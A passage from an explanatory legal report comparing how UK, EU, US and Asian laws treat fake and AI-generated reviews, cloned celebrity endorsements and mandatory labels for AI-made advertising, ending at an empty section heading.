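British law is clearer than American law on AI summaries, because the CMA's examples of consumer review information include "overall summaries". If a platform's software invents a product detail, such as a boiling time, or repeats one from fake reviews, the platform's liability depends on whether it took reasonable steps to prevent that, regardless of whether it counts as the author.

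The CMA's guidance does not set out exactly how much a platform must do, and the answer depends on the facts. *Preventing fake reviews*, by the law firm Travers Smith, says this leaves publishers in a difficult position. The Coalition for Trusted Reviews, an industry group, accepts that platforms should actively identify and remove fakes, but welcomed the CMA's recognition that one approach will not suit every business. Cripps' *Fake reviews you could be fined even if innocent* explains that the CMA expects more of large and high-risk platforms, so flexibility should help small sites. The three-person plumbing site could perhaps satisfy the duty by reading each review and checking doubtful ones with the customer. But it faces the same maximum fines as a merchant and has less money for legal advice on whether that is enough.

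The CMA gave businesses three months to adapt before it made enforcement a priority. It then checked more than 100 businesses' websites, as its *Online consumer reviews* describes, and sent advisory letters to 54 firms. The CMA reports that 90% of those firms made changes, but this figure doesn't measure how large the changes were or whether shoppers now see fewer fake reviews.

### Amazon, Google and three open investigations

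The CMA obtained its most detailed commitments under the previous law. In June 2021 it opened investigations into Amazon and Google over concerns that they were not doing enough about fake reviews. It accepted undertakings from Google in January 2025 and from Amazon in June 2025. Neither company admitted breaking the law.

Google agreed to improve its detection of fake reviews and to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that use them. It can stop businesses that repeatedly offend from receiving new reviews, and it can delete the reviews of people who repeatedly post fakes and ban them from posting more. Amazon made similar commitments on detection, with bans for sellers as well as reviewers. It also agreed to act against sellers that attach one product's good reviews to another product.

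These undertakings make the platform punish the merchant, which may deter a seller in another country more than a regulator can. A foreign kettle seller may not fear the CMA, but it needs its Amazon listing. Wired-Gov's *Fake Reviews and the DMCC Act* treats the Google agreement and the CMA's guidance as a framework that other platforms can follow. Still, the steps that are reasonable for Google may go far beyond what the law requires of a small booking site.

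The three open investigations into platforms and their moderators concern reviews that may have been left out and ratings that may have been inflated. Feefo moderated reviews for Autotrader, an online car marketplace. The CMA's *Feefo* (2026) describes concerns that some one-star reviews were not published on Autotrader or counted in its star ratings. Autotrader has promised to co-operate fully, according to Car Dealer Magazine. The CMA is also examining whether the ratings system of Just Eat, a food delivery platform, inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers. All three cases were still open in October 2026, according to Cochrane.

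In all three cases, the CMA is investigating whether shoppers saw too few bad reviews or inflated star ratings, and none of the firms is accused of letting in fakes. The cases will therefore clarify the risk of removing genuine reviews more than the effort required against AI-written ones. The CMA seems to take that risk seriously. Moderation can go wrong for commercial reasons as well as through caution, because a car marketplace earns its money from the dealers its users review.

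### European rules on checking and removing reviews

EU consumer law relies more on disclosure. Under Article 7(6) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader that gives access to reviews must say whether and how it ensures that they come from people who bought or used the product. A platform that checks nothing can comply with this provision by saying so. Few shoppers read such notices, so the disclosure may do little to protect them.

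Point 23b of the directive's blacklist is stricter but applies only to platforms that say their reviews come from real buyers or users. It bans them from saying so without taking reasonable and proportionate steps to check. A marketplace that headed its page "reviews from customers who own this kettle" would need some way to check this, such as matching accounts with orders. Before the ban applied, authorities checked 223 websites and could not confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure that their reviews were authentic, according to results the European Commission published in January 2022.

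The Digital Services Act governs what a platform must do about the reviews themselves. Like Section 230, it exempts a hosting service from liability for what its users post. It also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. But under the European law, a platform loses the exemption if it knows of illegal content and doesn't act quickly. Even then, it is liable only if someone shows that it broke another law.

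Anyone can send the platform a notice that a review is illegal. The notice counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful platform to recognise that the review is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A notice that says only "This review is fake" would probably not be enough, but a copy of the broker's message offering refunds for five-star kettle reviews, with a link to the review, probably would be.

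National courts can require more. In a 2016 case about the doctor-review site Jameda, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a site must investigate seriously when a doctor denies having treated the reviewer. The site must send the reviewer the complaint, ask them to describe the treatment, and request evidence such as an appointment slip. This could work well against chatbot-written reviews from invented patients, because there would be no appointment slip to provide. It also burdens honest patients, and some may let a truthful review be removed rather than search for documents.

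The Digital Services Act also tries to limit wrongful removal. A platform that deletes a review as illegal or against its terms must normally give the reviewer its reasons. Platforms must also offer an internal appeal, although those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from that duty. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the wider risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content.

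The hosting exemption covers information that users provide, so a platform's AI summaries are unlikely to qualify. A summary that gave a false boiling time could therefore be a misleading statement by the platform itself. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can also lose the exemption by playing an active role, such as helping to promote a seller's offers.

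### One undetected review in three legal systems

Suppose a broker pays someone to buy a kettle and post a five-star review. The buyer has a chatbot write that the kettle "boils in forty seconds", posts the review and receives a refund from the merchant. The marketplace marks the review as verified because a real account made a real purchase, and its software does not flag it. Weeks later, a rival merchant sends the marketplace the broker's message and a link to the review.

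| What happens | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The platform has not noticed the review | No duty to look for it | Must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out | Must say whether and how it checks reviews |
| The rival reports it with evidence | No duty to remove it | Must investigate, and remove it if fake | Must act quickly or lose the hosting exemption |
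| The platform deletes it | No duty to explain | Must correct the rating and review count | Must normally give the reviewer reasons |
| The platform's AI summary repeats the false claim | Unsettled | Must take reasonable steps to prevent misleading summaries | Probably liable for a misleading statement |

Failing to catch this one review would not in itself break British law. The CMA would look at the platform's systems, and a marketplace that checked purchases and watched for suspicious patterns might have done enough. The "verified" label could cause legal trouble in all three places if shoppers took it to mean that the platform had checked the reviewer's opinion and not just the order.

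The rival's report matters more for the other 103 fakes, because removing only the reported review would leave the kettle's average at 4.5 stars after rounding. In the EU, a notice about one review does not by itself give the platform knowledge of the others, although the largest platforms may have to look further as part of reducing risk. The British duty to investigate goes further, because a reasonable investigator who saw a broker offering refunds for kettle reviews would check the kettle's other reviews. An American marketplace has commercial reasons to do the same, but shoppers could not hold it liable for leaving all 104 in place.

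## Endorsements that copy a real person

A merchant that invents its reviewers harms shoppers and honest competitors. If it clones a famous actor's voice to praise its kettle, it also harms the actor, who loses a fee and control over what she appears to recommend. Famous actors often have the money and motive to sue, unlike a shopper who has lost thirty dollars.

BBB National Programs' *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* uses the term *digital replica* for a realistic AI-made depiction of an actual person. Synthetic performers are not recognisable as anyone real, and New York has a separate law on labelling them.

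The actor's consent removes only her own legal claim. If she licenses her voice for a kettle she has never used, and the clone says she uses it every morning, the advertisement still deceives shoppers. *FTC Regulations on AI Promotional Advertising of Live Events* explains that, under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, an advertiser may use a celebrity's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe that the celebrity still holds the view. If the actor does love the kettle but the merchant clones her without asking, she can sue even though what the advertisement tells shoppers may be true.

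### The right of publicity

The *right of publicity* is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. It comes from state law, which Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes as a patchwork. In general, the plaintiff must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity for commercial advantage without consent. The plaintiff usually doesn't have to be famous, although fame raises the damages. The plaintiff also doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived, so labelling the clone as AI-generated doesn't normally protect a merchant from liability.

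The right of publicity can cover imitation as well as copying. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), Frito-Lay had hired a singer to imitate Tom Waits's voice in a Doritos commercial. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 for the use of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages, and a federal appeals court upheld both. The TMCA's *Who Owns an AI Celebrity?* treats the case as a guide to AI voices, since a merchant that imitates a singer with software does much the same thing.

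A case against Lovo, which sells AI voices, extended this reasoning to a tool maker. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that Lovo bought recordings from them for $1,200 and $400 through a freelance marketplace, under false pretences, and then sold clones of their voices to subscribers. In July 2025 the federal trial court in Manhattan allowed their claims to proceed under New York's publicity law, its consumer-protection law and their contracts (Southern District of New York, 2025). Lovo had pointed out that New York's legislation on digital replicas covered only dead performers. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that the court nevertheless applied the older sections of the publicity law, which protect a living person's name, portrait, picture and voice.

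The court assumed that the actors' allegations were true and did not decide whether Lovo was liable. Under its reasoning, the actors did not have to trace the clones to a particular advertisement, because selling the voices could itself be the commercial use. This makes a voice-clone seller easier to sue than Rytr was, since Rytr's software did not copy anyone.

### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

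Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, bans commercial uses of a name, symbol or similar identifier that are likely to confuse people about who sponsors or approves a product. Courts treat a celebrity's persona as such an identifier. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the merchant meant to deceive, but must show likely confusion, which the state-law right of publicity doesn't require. A cartoon version of an actor that nobody would take for a real endorsement might therefore break only state law.

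The plaintiff also needs a commercial interest in their identity. In *Electra v. 59 Murray Enterprises* (2021), New York strip clubs used professional models' photographs in promotions without permission. A federal appeals court rejected the models' Lanham Act claims because they had not shown that the public recognised them. The public is even less likely to recognise an ordinary customer, who therefore has little chance of winning such a claim.

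According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the voice actors' Lanham Act claim against Lovo failed because the court held that a voice clone doesn't create a false association unless someone uses it to endorse or promote something. The natural defendants are therefore the merchant and its advertising agency. A tool maker or platform can also be liable for contributing to the violation, but usually only if it knew or had reason to know what its customer was doing.

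An early ruling in *Bouck v. Meta* may make it easier to sue a platform whose own AI tool writes or draws the advertisement. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that, under the court's approach, a plaintiff alleging false advertising could treat the platform as the advertisement's creator without proving what the platform knew. The ruling took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and other courts may not follow it.

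### Celebrity testimonials under the FTC rule

The FTC's 2024 rule bans false celebrity testimonials as well as false customer reviews. The FTC defines a celebrity testimonial as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the view of a well-known person who has used the product or had some other experience with it. A testimonial or review counts as false only if it misrepresents whether the person exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was.

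The cloned actor is a real person, so the FTC would rely on the false claim that she had used the kettle. If the clone only listed the kettle's features, as a spokesperson would, the FTC might have to rely on the general ban on deception instead. The possible defendants, and what each must have known to be liable, are the same as for customer testimonials.

The actor, like a shopper, cannot sue under the rule. It helps her mainly because the FTC might use it to stop the advertisement at public expense.

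### Salvador and Tranchin

DeAndrea Salvador, a North Carolina state senator, sued over an advertisement that used footage of her 2018 TED Talk about energy costs for poor families in the United States. DM9, a Brazilian advertising agency, made the two-minute video to promote Whirlpool's Consul appliances. Axios' *North Carolina senator sues over AI-generated likeness in Whirlpool ad* (2025) reports that the video added a line about São Paulo, seemingly in her voice. The video won a Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, which withdrew the prize after an investigation found AI-generated content. DM9 apologised and removed its chief creative officer, according to Courthouse News' *North Carolina state senator sues over AI-manipulated ad* (2025).

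Salvador sued Whirlpool, the advertising group Omnicom and several agencies in August 2025, claiming that they misappropriated her likeness and falsely implied she endorsed the appliances. The companies argue that a North Carolina court has no authority over them because they are based elsewhere and the advertisement was aimed at Brazilians. In May 2026 the judge let her lawyers request a small set of documents and question up to five witnesses on that point, but did not decide the motion to dismiss (Hoodline's *Charlotte Senator Snags Early Win In AI Deepfake Ad Showdown* (2026)). Although the defendants were well known and there had been a public apology, the court had still not settled whether she could sue there after nine months.

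In June 2026 Molly Tranchin, a Dallas influencer, sued the lingerie brand EBY over what she says is a partially nude AI deepfake of her on Instagram. The allegations are unproven. Casady (2026), in *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company's Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post*, reports that Tranchin has built a family-friendly image among her 400,000 followers. That should help her show commercial harm, because an influencer's income depends on what brands and followers think she stands for.

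A brand may have a defence if the person once agreed to be photographed. A model said she had consented to the use of her pictures on social media but found them on billboards. In July 2026 a federal court in California held that copyright law overrode her publicity claim. The law professor Tushnet (2026) doubts that the ruling was right in *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented*. The ruling may not help a brand that makes an AI clone, because a clone that speaks new words goes well beyond reusing a photograph. Influencers would still be wise to have their contracts mention AI.

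### Statutes that reach tool makers and platforms

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was the first state law written largely to address AI voice clones. It added voices to a publicity law that already protected names, photographs and likenesses in advertising. The act covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it, which could include a platform. It also covers suppliers of software whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's likenesses without authorisation. That test would exclude a general chatbot but probably cover an app that sells imitations of famous singers.

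Section 50-f of New York's Civil Rights Law, in effect since 2021, protects a person's identity for forty years after death. If the person lived in the state and their identity had commercial value, their heirs can sue over unauthorised use of their name, voice or likeness in advertising or on products, and can recover at least $2,000. The section would probably cover a company that sold a dead singer's cloned voice as a product. A newspaper or other medium that carries an advertisement is liable only if it knew the use was unauthorised. In December 2025 the state amended the section's provisions on digital replicas.

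Section 230 may protect platforms from state publicity claims. It has an exception for intellectual property law, but courts disagree about whether that includes state publicity rights. In 2007, the federal appeals court for the western states limited the exception to federal law. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the exception covered a television newsreader's state claim over the use of her photograph in dating advertisements on Facebook. Neither decision binds courts in Tennessee.

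The NO FAKES bill would settle this by creating a federal right and classing it as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230. The text that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A licence from a living adult could last at most ten years and would have to describe the intended uses. Labelling a replica as AI-made would not be a defence.

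Under the bill, a merchant would be liable only if it knew that the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. A merchant that carelessly bought a replica of an actor from an agency might therefore escape liability, although the FTC could still argue that it should have known. A tool maker would be liable if it designed or marketed its product mainly for making unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, or if the product had little other commercial use. This resembles the *Grokster* and Betamax reasoning that Ferguson applied to Rytr. After receiving a proper notice, a platform that hosts users' videos would have to remove the replica and any later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint, but it would have no general duty to look for replicas.

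The damages would be the victim's actual loss plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that is greater. A company that ran ten videos of the cloned actor would owe at least

10 × $25,000 = $250,000.

A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $5,000 each time it displayed or transmitted a replica, up to $750,000 per video. Victims could also obtain subpoenas to identify anonymous uploaders.

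The bill has wide support but is not law. The committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). On 30 September its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected, citing free speech (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). He asked whether the bill could cover satire or the AI videos that President Trump shares. The text excludes satire and parody, but a platform facing a removal notice would have to judge whether the content qualifies. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

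The table shows how these laws apply when a merchant uses a voice tool to clone a living actor's voice for one advertisement and runs it on a platform.

| Law | Merchant | Tool maker | Platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State right of publicity | Yes | Possibly, if it sells the voice itself | Unsettled (Section 230) |
| Lanham Act | Yes, if shoppers are likely to think she endorsed the kettle | If it knew or had reason to know | If it knew or had reason to know; possibly more if its own AI made the advertisement |
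| FTC rule | Yes, if the clone misstates her experience | Probably not | Probably not |
| ELVIS Act | Yes, if it knew the use was unauthorised | If unauthorised likenesses are the tool's main purpose | If it knew, subject to Section 230 |
| NO FAKES bill | If it knew or avoided knowing | If the tool is mainly for copying identified people | If it ignores a proper notice |

### India and England

India has no statute on personality rights, but its courts protect them through privacy, copyright and passing-off law. In December 2025 three film stars, NTR Jr., R. Madhavan and Shilpa Shetty, obtained orders from courts in Delhi and Mumbai against deepfakes, voice clones and unauthorised merchandise, within weeks of asking (National Law Review's *Lights, Camera, [AI] Action* (2025)). Judges can make these orders against unknown defendants and direct platforms to take material down, which helps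 when the advertiser is anonymous or abroad. But a judge may act before anyone has argued that a particular video is satire.

English law has no general right of publicity. A celebrity can sue for passing off, but must show that they have a valuable reputation and that the defendant falsely suggested they endorsed the product. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), a radio station had altered a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine so that the mobile phone in his hand became a radio. He won, and an appeal court set his damages at £25,000, the least he would have charged for a real endorsement.

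### Ordinary customers

A merchant can copy its own customers as well as celebrities. It has their names and perhaps their photographs, and it can have a chatbot write reviews on their behalf, as Lambency Detailing did in Singapore. The FTC's rule fits this case awkwardly because the customers exist and did use the service. If the text describes the work accurately, the main falsehood is that the customer wrote it, and the FTC might prefer to rely on the general ban on deception.

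Customers whose names a merchant puts on fake reviews often have a claim under state publicity law, since a review that a merchant writes about itself is advertising. They seldom sue. Most never find out, because few people search for their own names in a business's reviews. A common first name with no photograph also may not identify anyone. Those who do find out can usually get the review removed by complaining, and have lost no money. California's statute sets minimum damages at $750, far less than a lawsuit costs, and makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so a customer with a weak case risks having to pay the merchant's. The NO FAKES bill would offer larger sums, but only for copied voices and appearances, not for a written review under someone's name.

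The exceptions tend to involve humiliation. *False endorsement collides with ad tech in US case* (Ritti, 2026) reports that a college freshman sued the operators of the messaging app Meete in Tennessee in April 2026, after a sexually charged advertisement used a ten-second clip from her TikTok video. A five-star kettle review that a stranger posts under a customer's name does much less damage.

Class actions could make small claims worth bringing, especially against a company that used thousands of names. In March 2026 a federal judge let a former teacher pursue part of a proposed class action against the genealogy company Ancestry.com for using the names and likenesses of students and teachers to sell subscriptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026). If our merchant's small car-polishing firm used fifty Californian customers'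 names, the minimum damages would total only 50 × $750 = $37,500, so the customers would be unlikely to find a lawyer willing to work for a share of the winnings.

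## Laws that require AI-made endorsements to be labelled

Under a labelling law, leaving off the label is itself the offence, whereas most of the laws described so far require showing that an endorsement misled people or copied somebody. If our merchant advertises the kettle with an AI-generated video of a delighted owner, a regulator has to find out how the merchant made the video, but not whether any shopper believed it.

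Some of these laws require advertisers to put a visible notice in the advertisement. Others require tool makers to put a hidden mark, such as a watermark or a provenance record, in everything their software produces, so that other software can recognise it.

### The case for labels

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, is the main sponsor of these laws in the United States. Two of its officers, Damon and Bennett (2025), wrote to New York's governor that computer-generated people had become indistinguishable from real ones, and that a disclosure would immediately tell viewers which they were watching. In California, the union argued that "people deserve to know who is selling to them", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026).

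The union also openly wants to protect its members' work. It told California's legislators that disclosure would give advertisers and consumers a clear choice about replacing human performers. Angelique Ashby, the state senator who wrote the California bill, said that undisclosed synthetic performers deceive consumers and threaten the state's entertainment workforce.

The committee's own reasons had more to do with shopping. An AI-generated person can look flawless in a way that no real person can, which matters in an advertisement for face cream. Some people may also want to know whether a company hires human actors before they buy from it. New York's official justification, which the law firm MSK quotes, is that synthetic performers "contribute to a false news narrative", a concern that has little to do with ordinary product advertising.

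A labelling requirement is also practical because a merchant usually knows whether it filmed a person, while shoppers, platforms and regulators have to guess. Adding a line of text takes the merchant almost no effort and saves everyone else from having to work out whether the person is real.

### New York's law on synthetic performers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first of these state laws in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026 as section 396-b of New York's General Business Law. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines a *synthetic performer* as a digital figure that generative AI or a software algorithm has created or modified, and that is meant to pass for a human performer but not for any particular person viewers could recognise. The performance must be visual or audiovisual, so our merchant could publish 500 written reviews generated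 by a chatbot without breaking this law.

New York's synthetic performer disclosure law may cover still pictures. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a law firm's clause-by-clause analysis, lists AI-generated models in product photographs among the likely cases. If a merchant puts a generated portrait of "Karen, mother of three" beside her invented testimonial, the law arguably requires a label only for the portrait.

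The duty to label falls on a business that produces or creates an advertisement for its own goods or services, and only if it has actual knowledge that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. The law firm Croke Fairchild thinks the better reading puts primary responsibility on the brand, because an advertising agency isn't selling the advertised product. Another firm, ArentFox Schiff, notes that the knowledge requirement protects an advertiser whose agency used a synthetic performer without telling it.

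These two limits leave a gap. Suppose an agency delivers twelve videos of satisfied kettle owners and never mentions that software generated them. The merchant has a duty to label the videos but doesn't know they are AI-made, and that duty probably doesn't extend to the agency, which does know. Under the FTC's rule the merchant could still be liable, because it should have known. New York's original bill would have counted the knowledge of an "agent or employee", but the legislature dropped those words.

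The law has several exceptions:

- It doesn't apply to audio advertisements, so a radio spot can use an invented voice without a notice.
- It doesn't apply where the only use of AI is to translate a human performer's words.
- Advertisements for films, games and similar works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer consistently with the work itself.
- Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other media are not liable for carrying an unlabelled advertisement.

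Advertising lawyers find the law's remaining scope unclear. Mon (2026), in *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect*, asks whether an AI-generated face in a crowd needs a label. According to the trade site Net Influencer, Samantha Rothaus of the law firm Davis+Gilbert made a similar point about shots that show only part of a body, and criticised the exception for voices. The law also does not define "conspicuously". Croke Fairchild suggests wording such as "AI-generated performer", placed close to the figure and kept on screen long enough to read.

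The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't define a violation. If our merchant runs ten unlabelled videos and each one counts, it owes

$1,000 + 9 × $5,000 = $46,000.

If the whole campaign counts as one violation, the advertiser owes $1,000, which is less than some actors charge for a day's work. Even the larger figure is below the FTC's maximum penalty for one fake review.

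Consumers can't sue under the labelling law itself. National Law Review suggests that plaintiffs may try to use a missing label as evidence in a claim under section 349, the state's general law against deceptive practices. They would still have to show that the missing label misled people in a way that mattered, which the state doesn't have to show under the labelling law.

Enforcement has hardly begun. The state attorney general's office has said it is receiving complaints from the public, but it has announced no penalties. At the end of August, Croke Fairchild knew of no official guidance on the law and no major lawsuit challenging it.

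### Hawaii and California

In July 2026, Hawaii enacted a law virtually identical to New York's, according to Kelley Drye's *Hawaii Enacts a “Synthetic Performer” Law*. The firm expects that an advertiser who complies with New York's law will comply with Hawaii's too.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on 16 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), which reproduces the final text, notes that most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. The law covers invented voices as well as faces, so the radio spot that needs no notice in New York would need one in California. It applies only to generative AI, and only where the synthetic performer appears "prominently", meaning that it demonstrates the product, delivers the commercial message or reacts to it. An AI-generated crowd in the background needs no label.

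The text does not require actual knowledge. The label's wording must be close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". A platform or broadcaster has to stop showing an unlabelled advertisement only after someone serves it with a court order.

The word "prominently" looks like a compromise. A coalition including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had asked for much more, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026). It wanted labels required only where the synthetic performer was likely to deceive people about something material, thirty days to correct mistakes, and a $25,000 cap on penalties. The final text includes none of these. Prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law, and the coalition feared that they would count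 each showing of an advertisement as a violation. A video shown 10,000 times could then, in theory, cost $25 million, although a court must weigh the seriousness of the conduct and what the defendant can afford.

California's legislature also considered a separate rule for advertisements in which an AI-generated figure poses as a doctor to sell health products. That bill stalled in committee in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026). Advertisements with AI-generated doctors will therefore need the same notice as those with AI-generated customers.

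Since August 2026, a second Californian law, the AI Transparency Act, has required the makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden, detectable mark in the images, video and audio those systems produce. From January 2027, large platforms must help users see these marks. The act does not cover text, so it excludes nearly all reviews.

### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI-generated text, but it gives different duties to the company that makes the AI system (the *provider*) and the person or business that uses it (the *deployer*).

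The provider must mark the system's text, image, audio and video output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The mark must be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible. Systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. A tool that corrects a hotel guest's spelling would therefore be exempt, but a chatbot that turns six words into a paragraph probably would not.

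The deployer must tell people that content is AI-made or altered if it is a *deepfake* or text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic.

An ordinary product review almost certainly doesn't count as text on a matter of public interest, because whether a kettle pours neatly concerns people thinking of buying that kettle rather than the public. A review warning that the handle melts and burns people comes closer, since product safety concerns the public. But a customer who uses AI to write one at home would still have no duty to label it, because the act doesn't treat someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity as a deployer.

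A merchant that posts AI-generated fake reviews is using AI professionally, so whether it must label them depends on the "public interest" limit. The act also exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A merchant that posts under an invented customer's name would have trouble relying on this exemption because it has hidden its responsibility for the text.

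The invented video customer is harder to classify. She resembles no existing person, which suggests that the video isn't a deepfake. But the kettle exists, and the video falsely appears to show somebody using it in a real kitchen, so a regulator could reasonably argue that the video resembles existing objects or events. Labelling it is the safe course for an honest advertiser. The cloned celebrity is clearly a deepfake, and her consent doesn't remove the duty to disclose.

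Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, gave makers of systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, including text from chatbots. It didn't delay the deployers' duty to disclose.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies. If our kettle seller has a turnover of €400,000, it could be fined at most €12,000 for an unlabelled deepfake.

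The European Commission has also organised a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, drafted by independent experts. The drafts of December 2025 and March 2026 called for providers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique is reliable enough. They also proposed a common EU icon for deployers. A company can sign the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 50, and one that declines must demonstrate it by other means.

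### China and South Korea

China's rules put duties on nearly everyone who handles AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, effective 1 September 2025.

Tool makers must add a visible notice to output that could confuse the public. For text this can be a line at the beginning or end. They must also record in the file's metadata that the content is artificial, who made it and a reference number. Anyone who posts AI-generated content online must declare it. Platforms must then check the metadata and tell readers how sure they are:

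1. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
2. If there is no such metadata but the poster has declared it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
3. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

Pasting a review into a text box removes the file's metadata, so the labelling of reviews depends mostly on the poster's honesty and the platform's ability to find traces of AI generation. A user can also ask the tool maker for a copy without the visible notice, and the maker may agree if it has made the user's own labelling duties clear. This is convenient for a broker, but the maker must record who asked and keep that log for at least six months.

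The measures forbid removing, altering or forging labels, and supplying tools for doing so. They set no fines of their own and leave punishment to the authorities under existing laws.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts its duties on companies that develop AI or offer services based on it. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and label its output as AI-generated. If people could mistake generated sound, images or video for reality, the company must make clear that the material is AI-generated. Companies that fail to give the advance notice, or ignore an order to correct a breach, can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

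Those duties do not cover a merchant that only uses such a service. In December 2025 the South Korean government therefore announced a separate plan for advertising, after a wave of advertisements in which AI-generated experts and celebrities promoted food and medicines. Under the plan, anyone who makes or posts an AI-generated photograph or video as an advertisement would have to label it, and platforms would have to make sure that advertisers comply. Courts could award up to five times the damage against those who knowingly spread false information.

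### Four endorsements under the labelling laws

The table applies the laws in force, and California's new law, to four endorsements of our kettle. In the first, a chatbot writes a review by a customer who doesn't exist. In the second, a real customer uses a chatbot to word an honest review. In the third, an AI-generated woman says in an advertisement that she loves her kettle. In the fourth, a video uses a clone of a famous actor.

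| Law | AI-written fake review | AI-worded true review | Invented video customer | Cloned celebrity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, Hawaii | No label | No label | Label, if the merchant knows | No label |
| California (SB 1050) | No label | No label | Label | No label |
| EU, tool maker | Hidden mark | Hidden mark, unless AI only edited | Hidden mark | Hidden mark |
| EU, user of the tool | Probably no label | No label | Disputed | Label |
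| China | Label | Label | Label | Label |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Label from the tool maker | Label from the tool maker | Label from the tool maker | Label from the tool maker |

Labelling laws everywhere treat the fraudulent written review and the honest one nearly the same, because a label shows only how someone produced the text. In China, the honest customer has to declare the chatbot's help, which may well make readers trust the review less.

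The American laws define a synthetic performer as someone who isn't recognisable, so they don't cover cloned celebrities. Those celebrities have to rely on the right of publicity and the other claims described earlier, and shoppers have to rely on the FTC.

These laws don't cover misleading endorsements made by people, such as fifty reviews that one person wrote under fifty names, a testimonial from a paid actor posing as a customer, or a five-star review that a real customer gave in return for a free product. A strict labelling law even gives merchants a small reason to prefer such endorsements to AI-generated ones.

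Labelling laws put other honest speech at risk besides the hotel guest's review. Suppose a customer is happy to praise a kettle but doesn't want to appear on camera, so the merchant has an avatar deliver her exact words. The testimonial is genuine, but in California the merchant must add a notice such as "no human performer is depicted", and many viewers would take that to mean that no customer exists. The merchant can add that the words are a real customer's, if the advertisement has room for a second notice.

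### Experiments on AI labels

The value of labels depends partly on how people respond to them. Two sets of experiments from 2025 produced differing results on this.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Over nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

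Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found in every one that people and companies lost trust when they admitted using AI. Students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for marking about 16% less, and investors trusted a firm that disclosed AI in its advertising about 18% less. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so a company that expects to be caught loses less trust by admitting it.

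The two studies' results are compatible. Readers can judge an argument about student athletes on its merits, whoever wrote it, but trust in a professor or a firm depends on what people think of their conduct. A testimonial seems closer to the second case, because it is worth little unless a real customer owned the product, so labelling an invented customer as AI-made should reduce the merchant's sales. This is a guess, since neither study tested product reviews or counted purchases.

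If the guess is right, it also explains why merchants would avoid labels. An honest merchant that labels its avatar would lose trust that a dishonest one keeps by saying nothing.

### Sellers who leave off the label

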